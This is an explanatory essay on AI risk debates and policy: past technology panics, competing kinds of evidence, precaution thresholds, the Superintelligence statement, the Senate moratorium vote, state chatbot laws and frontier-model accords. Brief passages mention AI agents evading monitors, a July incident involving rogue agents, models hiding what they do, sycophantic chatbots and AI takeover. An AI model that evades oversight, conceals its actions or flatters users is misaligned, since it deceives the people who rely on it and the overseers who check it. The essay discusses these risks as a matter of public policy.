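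An argument from past panics about technology depends on how the cases were collected. Suppose people have raised 100 alarms about new technologies and 30 were justified. People remember the justified ones, such as those about asbestos or leaded petrol, as hazards and the other 70 as panics. A study of "past panics" will then find only false alarms, and would have done so even if 90 of the 100 alarms had been justified. A fair test would list alarms when they are raised, before anyone knows whether they are justified.

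Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the worst predictions didn't come true. In an editorial, the New York Times took comfort from the way people restrained nuclear weapons. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* discusses the editorial and objects that a society must recognise a danger before it can restrain it, and that people find extinction very hard to imagine.

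A false alarm about one harm does not show that a technology is safe. Preston's worry about what crime serials did to children's nerves now seems quaint, but radio was dangerous in a very different way. In 1994 a radio station in Rwanda urged its listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours.

A past false alarm is good evidence against a new alarm when both rest on the same reasoning and people did little to prevent the harm predicted the first time. Preston inferred addiction from children's eagerness to listen, so her mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys in which teenagers call themselves addicted to their phones. It is almost no evidence about whether an AI agent can evade its monitors. The historical record helps even less with warnings of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

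### The evidence each side trusts

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to study AI in use. Their work (listed in *At a glance*) includes a study of 78 election deepfakes, research on how reliable AI agents are, and two case studies from August 2026 in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. People alarmed about AI rely more on insiders' reports, models' behavior in laboratories, and how fast test scores are rising.

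| Evidence | Who relies on it most | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption data | Narayanan and Kapoor | How much people use AI | What a company runs on its own servers |
| Field studies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Whether AI can finish messy, real tasks | Models released since the study |
| Past technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor, Orben | How societies usually adapt | Features that no earlier technology had |
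| Insider warnings | Harris, existential-risk advocates | What staff see before the public does | Whether their fears are justified |
| Laboratory tests | Existential-risk advocates | What a model does under set conditions | How often those conditions occur |
| Capability trends | The *AI 2027* authors | How fast scores improve | Whether higher scores mean useful work |

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good criticism of test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at recalling, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between scores and usefulness but disagrees with them about its size.

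Warnings from insiders have a similar problem. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, he warned that many of the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believe, but their sincerity doesn't make them right, and people who fear AI may be more likely than others to work on it.

But no one could have predicted the July attack from adoption data. The agents belonged to one company, did no useful work and would not have appeared in any survey of working hours. The evidence Narayanan and Kapoor trust seems clearly better for questions about jobs, but tests and incidents inside the companies are more relevant to questions about control, even though they are harder for outsiders to check.

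Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029, so that failure would be weaker evidence about which view is right than success would be. According to a comment in the *misnomer* discussion, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In their joint statement, the two groups said they were working together on measures that would show early which future was coming.

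## When to act, and what each camp asks for

Governments have to decide now whether and how to regulate chatbots and the most capable models, while researchers still disagree about how dangerous either is. Harris and Raskin argue from the experience of social media that lawmakers who wait for proof of harm act too late, because by then society depends on the product.

### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

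The reformers stress the drawbacks of acting late, but acting early in ignorance has drawbacks too. The US Congress made rules for the internet years before Facebook existed. It passed Section 230 in 1996, and in 1998 it set 13 as the age at which websites could collect a child's data without a parent's consent. Both rules became entrenched along with the platforms, and campaigners have spent years trying to change them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

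Amy Orben, who co-wrote the 0.4% paper and described the cycle of technology panics, thinks slow research makes the dilemma worse. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that technology companies leave most safety research to independent scientists, who have little money and can't get the data they need, so good causal evidence arrives late. Governments hesitate to regulate without it, which gives companies even less reason to pay for the research. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety without causal evidence that they also declined to fund.

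Chatbots change faster than social media feeds did. A researcher who began a two-year study of teenagers using GPT-4o in early 2025 would have lost the product halfway through, when OpenAI removed it from the consumer app.

Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms, as drivers already report crashes and doctors report side effects. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. A panel might decide, for example, that a few hundred consistent reports about late-night chatbot use justify a trial of an automatic cut-off at midnight, while researchers are still working out whether late-night use causes the harm. The panel would ask for less evidence if a company obstructs research or hides its own safety tests, which gives companies a reason to open their records.

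Like lawsuits, registries of reports don't show how common a harm is. But Orben and Matias would use them to decide what to test, which is a much smaller step than imposing a rule on a whole country. Their proposal also puts more emphasis on speed than *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Przybylski. That paper calls for researchers to fix the recurring faults in studies of young people and the internet before many similar studies of AI appear. Fixing those faults would help, but it wouldn't necessarily produce results sooner.

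### How likely does a harm have to be?

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the probability of a harm of 100 units. If the probability without the precaution is *p*, the precaution prevents 50*p* units of harm on average, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 2%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the product of the harm and the share of the risk it removes.

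The alternative to acting now is often to wait and see. Suppose the probability of harm is 5%. Acting now costs 1 for the precaution and leaves an expected loss of 2.5, for a total of 3.5. A government that waits pays nothing if the harm never appears. If the harm does appear, suppose the government pays 10 for a late remedy that prevents half of it. The remedy and the remaining harm then add up to a loss of 60, or an expected loss of 3 at a 5% probability. Waiting is the better choice in this example, even though the late remedy costs ten times as much as the precaution.

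If the late remedy prevents only a fifth of the harm, the loss rises to 90, or 4.5 on average, and the government should have acted early. Australia's age limit reduced the share of children with accounts by about a fifth in its first three months. So the reformers' lesson depends mainly on how badly late remedies work, and much less on how expensive they are. Leaded petrol was deeply entrenched too, but governments eventually got rid of it.

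Extinction can't be remedied after it happens, and the harm is so large that the threshold for acting is close to zero. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the total is $80 quadrillion. A precaution that costs $1 trillion and halves the risk is then worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1 in 40,000. Counting future generations lowers the threshold further.

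In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) turns this reasoning into a slogan: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He uses it to criticize a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude benchmark of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He concludes that the burden of proof falls mostly on people who want to dismiss the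 danger, just as it falls mostly on the prosecution in a criminal court because a wrongful conviction is so bad.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that experts' estimates are usually rough and contested, and that decision-makers have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is Pascal's mugging, in which somebody gets his way by threatening a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. Price admits that his principle could be abused like this, but says it doesn't matter here because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

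The second reply relies on the surveys and forecasts, which are poor evidence of the true probability. But even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 150 times the threshold of 1 in 40,000. A person could think the warnings are greatly exaggerated and still estimate a probability well above that threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject policy built on such estimates, partly because the numbers are poor. Their stronger objection is to the assumption that the precaution halves the risk. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that keeping powerful models in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would make those few companies single points of failure. If they are right, the precaution could increase the danger. Suppose a pause in AI development lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but also raises it by 0.2 by moving development to less careful companies. Because extinction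 is on both sides of the calculation, the pause is then a mistake, and a bigger one the more one values survival.

They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to limit damage and recover, through measures such as better computer security that would help whether or not AI turns out to be ordinary. People worried about existential risk reply that nobody recovers from extinction. That is true, but good security would also make an AI takeover harder. Price claims only that people should take the risk seriously. His principle easily justifies research, monitoring and incident reports, which are cheap and easy to stop, but justifying a worldwide ban also requires an argument that it would work.

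### What the four groups want

An open model is one whose developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and change it. The last column of the table shows how such models affect each group's demands.

| Group | Main demands | When rules should apply | What open models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-harm reformers | Liability for harmful products, duties of safe design, protection of children | Before a product has many users | Nobody runs a downloaded chatbot on the user's behalf, so there may be nobody to regulate |
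| Existential-risk advocates | Limits on the most capable models, international agreement | Before anyone builds a system that people can't control | Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it |
| Present-harm critics | Audits, rights for people whom AI affects, protection of workers | Now, for systems already in use | Outsiders can inspect the model, but so can people who make deepfake pornography |
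| Less alarmed researchers | Resilience, rules for particular uses, better evidence | When evidence supports a particular rule | Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and power is less concentrated |

The camps conflict most directly over open models. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran on OpenAI's computers. If the company had published the model, anyone who preferred the flattery could have kept it. Existential-risk advocates see that as a reason to forbid the release of very capable models. People who mainly worry about a handful of companies controlling AI think the same ban would benefit those companies. Present-harm critics have reasons to support and oppose the ban, because they want to inspect models but also want to stop some of what people do with them.

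Protecting children also conflicts with privacy. To treat children differently, a company has to find out which users are children, usually by checking documents, scanning faces or guessing from behaviour. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, complained that some laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The problem is real, though industry has its own reasons to point it out.

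The groups agree most about disclosure. People in all four want companies to report serious incidents and let outsiders check their claims, and Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed much of this jointly with the *AI 2027* team. The agreement is somewhat limited, because they want audits to check different things. A present-harm critic wants to know whether software turns down qualified Black applicants, while an existential-risk advocate wants to know whether a model hides what it is doing, so a company could pass one audit and fail the other.

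### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, tried to unite many of these people behind a single demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

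The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026, but the launch was on 22 October 2025. Nolan (2025) reported it for Fortune that day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. By July 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

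People known for warning about existential risk signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. So did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Prince Harry and Meghan, who campaign for children's safety online, also signed. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt gave reasons that a campaign against social media might give. He asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising.

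Harris signed too. In a post quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he wrote that neither the United States nor China wins by building something much smarter than itself that it can't control. As evidence that the two countries can cooperate, he cited their agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, which he said President Xi had personally asked for. That agreement is encouraging but easier to keep than a ban on superintelligence, because neither country had much to gain from letting AI launch its missiles.

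In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current, unregulated pace. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% includes people who were undecided or wanted only modest rules.

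Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive. He thought a real prohibition would require a global body with enormous power, which might be more dangerous than the technology. The condition about safety also troubled him, because he couldn't see how researchers would learn to make superintelligence safe if they weren't allowed to work on anything close to it. Tegmark answered that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Others replied that governments already ban unsafe products without creating a world government.

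Tegmark's comparison works for the principle but not for enforcement. An inspector can see a nine-year-old in a factory, but it is less clear what an inspector of AI would look for, because the institute's own documents define superintelligence slightly differently. The statement describes it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the threshold in the press release is only "most". A system that is excellent at coding, mathematics and persuasion but poor at other tasks might be legal under the first definition and illegal under the second.

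The essay that quotes Harris defends the statement's vagueness. It argues that the statement is meant to show people how many others already oppose a rush to superintelligence, and that detailed rules can come later. Harris applies the same theory of common knowledge to *The AI Doc*.

### The vote against a moratorium

A few months before the statement, a similar mix of people had won a fight over legislation. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. The Senate version pressured states by tying the ban to federal broadband money.

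Child-safety groups became central when Ted Cruz, the senator leading the effort, tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long campaigned on children's safety online. Their compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws that protected children, or performers' voices and likenesses. But a law was exempt only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against child abuse, explained in *Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down* that the bill defined AI so broadly that companies could have challenged almost any child-safety law in court.

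Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). On 30 June more than 130 organisations sent Senate leaders a joint letter against the compromise. They included Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group; the Center for Humane Technology; the Future of Life Institute; and Data & Society, a research institute that studies present harms.

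That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal. In a statement quoted in Transparency Coalition's *Senate strikes AI regulation ban from budget bill* (2025), she warned that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to strike it from the bill, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

The 99-1 vote exaggerates how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clearly going to lose, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* credits labour groups, state officials and advocates for children's privacy. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* gives more weight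 to conservative activists such as Mike Davis, who went on Bannon's show and asked viewers to call their senators. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the parents, but Blackburn's change of mind ended the compromise, and she listed children first among her reasons.

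Some of the allies didn't think much of each other's concerns. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, written from the existential-risk side, criticizes Blackburn for focusing on "the wrong threats", such as child safety, but praises her for recognizing that if Congress won't regulate AI, it shouldn't stop the states from doing so. People who disagree about which harm matters most can easily unite against a law that would block rules on any of those harms, but it is harder for them to write a law together.

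### Chatbots in the statehouses

Since that vote, states have been most active on chatbots. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). On 10 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a package that limits children's chatbot sessions and keeps teenagers off "addictive" social media (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

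The chatbot part, known as Adam's Law, follows the reformers' lesson about timing quite closely. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially changed version. It must also have a plan for users who talk about suicide. By default, a child's account has notifications and long-term memory switched off, and use is limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, with some exceptions on memory for children 16 and over. A company can avoid checking ages by applying the same protections to everyone.

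These rules are easy to verify, since anyone with a test account and a clock can check a one-hour limit. It is much less clear whether two hours is the right amount, because the trials of chatbot use so far can't show how much use is harmful. But the two-hour figure is a default that parents can change, which makes it close to the sort of correctable rule Collingridge recommended.

New York went further on 28 October. Its law bans chatbots from giving users under 18 the impression that the chatbot is alive, feels emotions or has a personal relationship with them, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). It also forbids "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, as The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes. The ban takes effect in January 2027.

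This is the first of these laws to directly target sycophancy, the behaviour that made OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update. That is a good target, but courts will need a way to tell flattery from encouragement. The law also bars chatbots from presenting what they write as personal opinion. If a 15-year-old asks whether her essay is any good, the answer "I think the ending is weak" might break that rule, even though sycophantic chatbots lack this kind of candour. Tech:NYC, which represents the industry in New York, complained about vague language. Common Sense Media called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

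### Rules for frontier developers

Laws about the most powerful models have moved more slowly and require less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia tried to address both concerns in one bill. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for their most capable models, and a child-protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that children were likely to access. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House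 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator with almost 70% of the primary vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

The White House has kept looking for other ways to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a plan in March for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement in July. None of these is a statute. But in May, with lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, the best-known state law against discrimination by AI, with a weaker one that relies on notices. This was a setback for present-harm critics in a year when child-safety groups made progress.

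The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In its first form, it would have barred states from placing new duties on those developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. State laws protecting children would have survived. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive in those areas too. She may have to go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*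 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Harris wants governments to outlaw a version of that practice, while Trahan would let it continue under inspection.

Trahan's chances improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may not care about loss of control over AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

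### Calls to slow down, and the White House accord

The pause letter of 2023 came mostly from outside the leading companies. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Dario Amodei, the head of one of those companies, Anthropic, made a related argument in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

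Neither of them promised to slow down alone, as the race premise predicts. Pacing is also a much weaker demand than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because it assumes that companies will keep developing AI, only more slowly and while being monitored.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers. Companies will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the results. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no formal way to enforce it.

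The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor by the end of 2026, and they aim to have the directors' committee meet by the end of January 2027. These are sensible measures, and OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software in July shows why a company needs a second team to check. But OpenAI could have taken all of them before July without an accord. Without penalties, outsiders will mostly have to rely on what the companies and their auditors choose to publish.

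The government has kept some pressure on the companies. The FTC is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair and a vice chair of the task force, has warned that companies may use safety worries to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Present-harm critics have made the same complaint since 2023, though most would draw the opposite conclusion about regulation.

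### Is child safety a cover for something else?

Opponents of AI regulation often accuse child-safety campaigners of serving another cause. After the moratorium failed, Cruz said that his deal had protected children but that "outside interests" had killed it, and he blamed groups that wanted to use state laws "to mandate woke AI". When the House passed a package of online child-safety bills in the summer of 2026, Miller (2026) wrote in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, that the debate wasn't about child safety alone.

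This claim has some merit. The Future of Life Institute set out to reduce extreme risks from technology, and in March 2026 it announced that it would help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. A sceptic will suspect that it chose the subject because voters are more easily persuaded by a grieving mother than by an argument about instrumental convergence. The institute has also given money to Harris's Center, partly for shared messaging.

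The charge also applies in the other direction, because people who want less regulation of AI have offered to protect children. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital copies of people's voices and faces. Free-speech groups objected.

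Child-safety groups can reply that they have reasons of their own. Garcia sued Character.AI seven months before anyone in Congress proposed the moratorium. The compromise that Cruz says protected children had an exemption with a condition that companies could have used in court, and campaigners said so at the time. That objection is enough to explain why they turned it down, without assuming a hidden motive.

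A campaigner's motives are also not evidence of whether a two-hour limit helps a lonely 14-year-old. When a bill combines several aims, it is more useful to ask whether each part would deserve support alone. Fiefia's Utah bill could be split quite easily, since the child-protection plan and the plan for frontier models are separate duties. At the December panel he made a similar division, leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.
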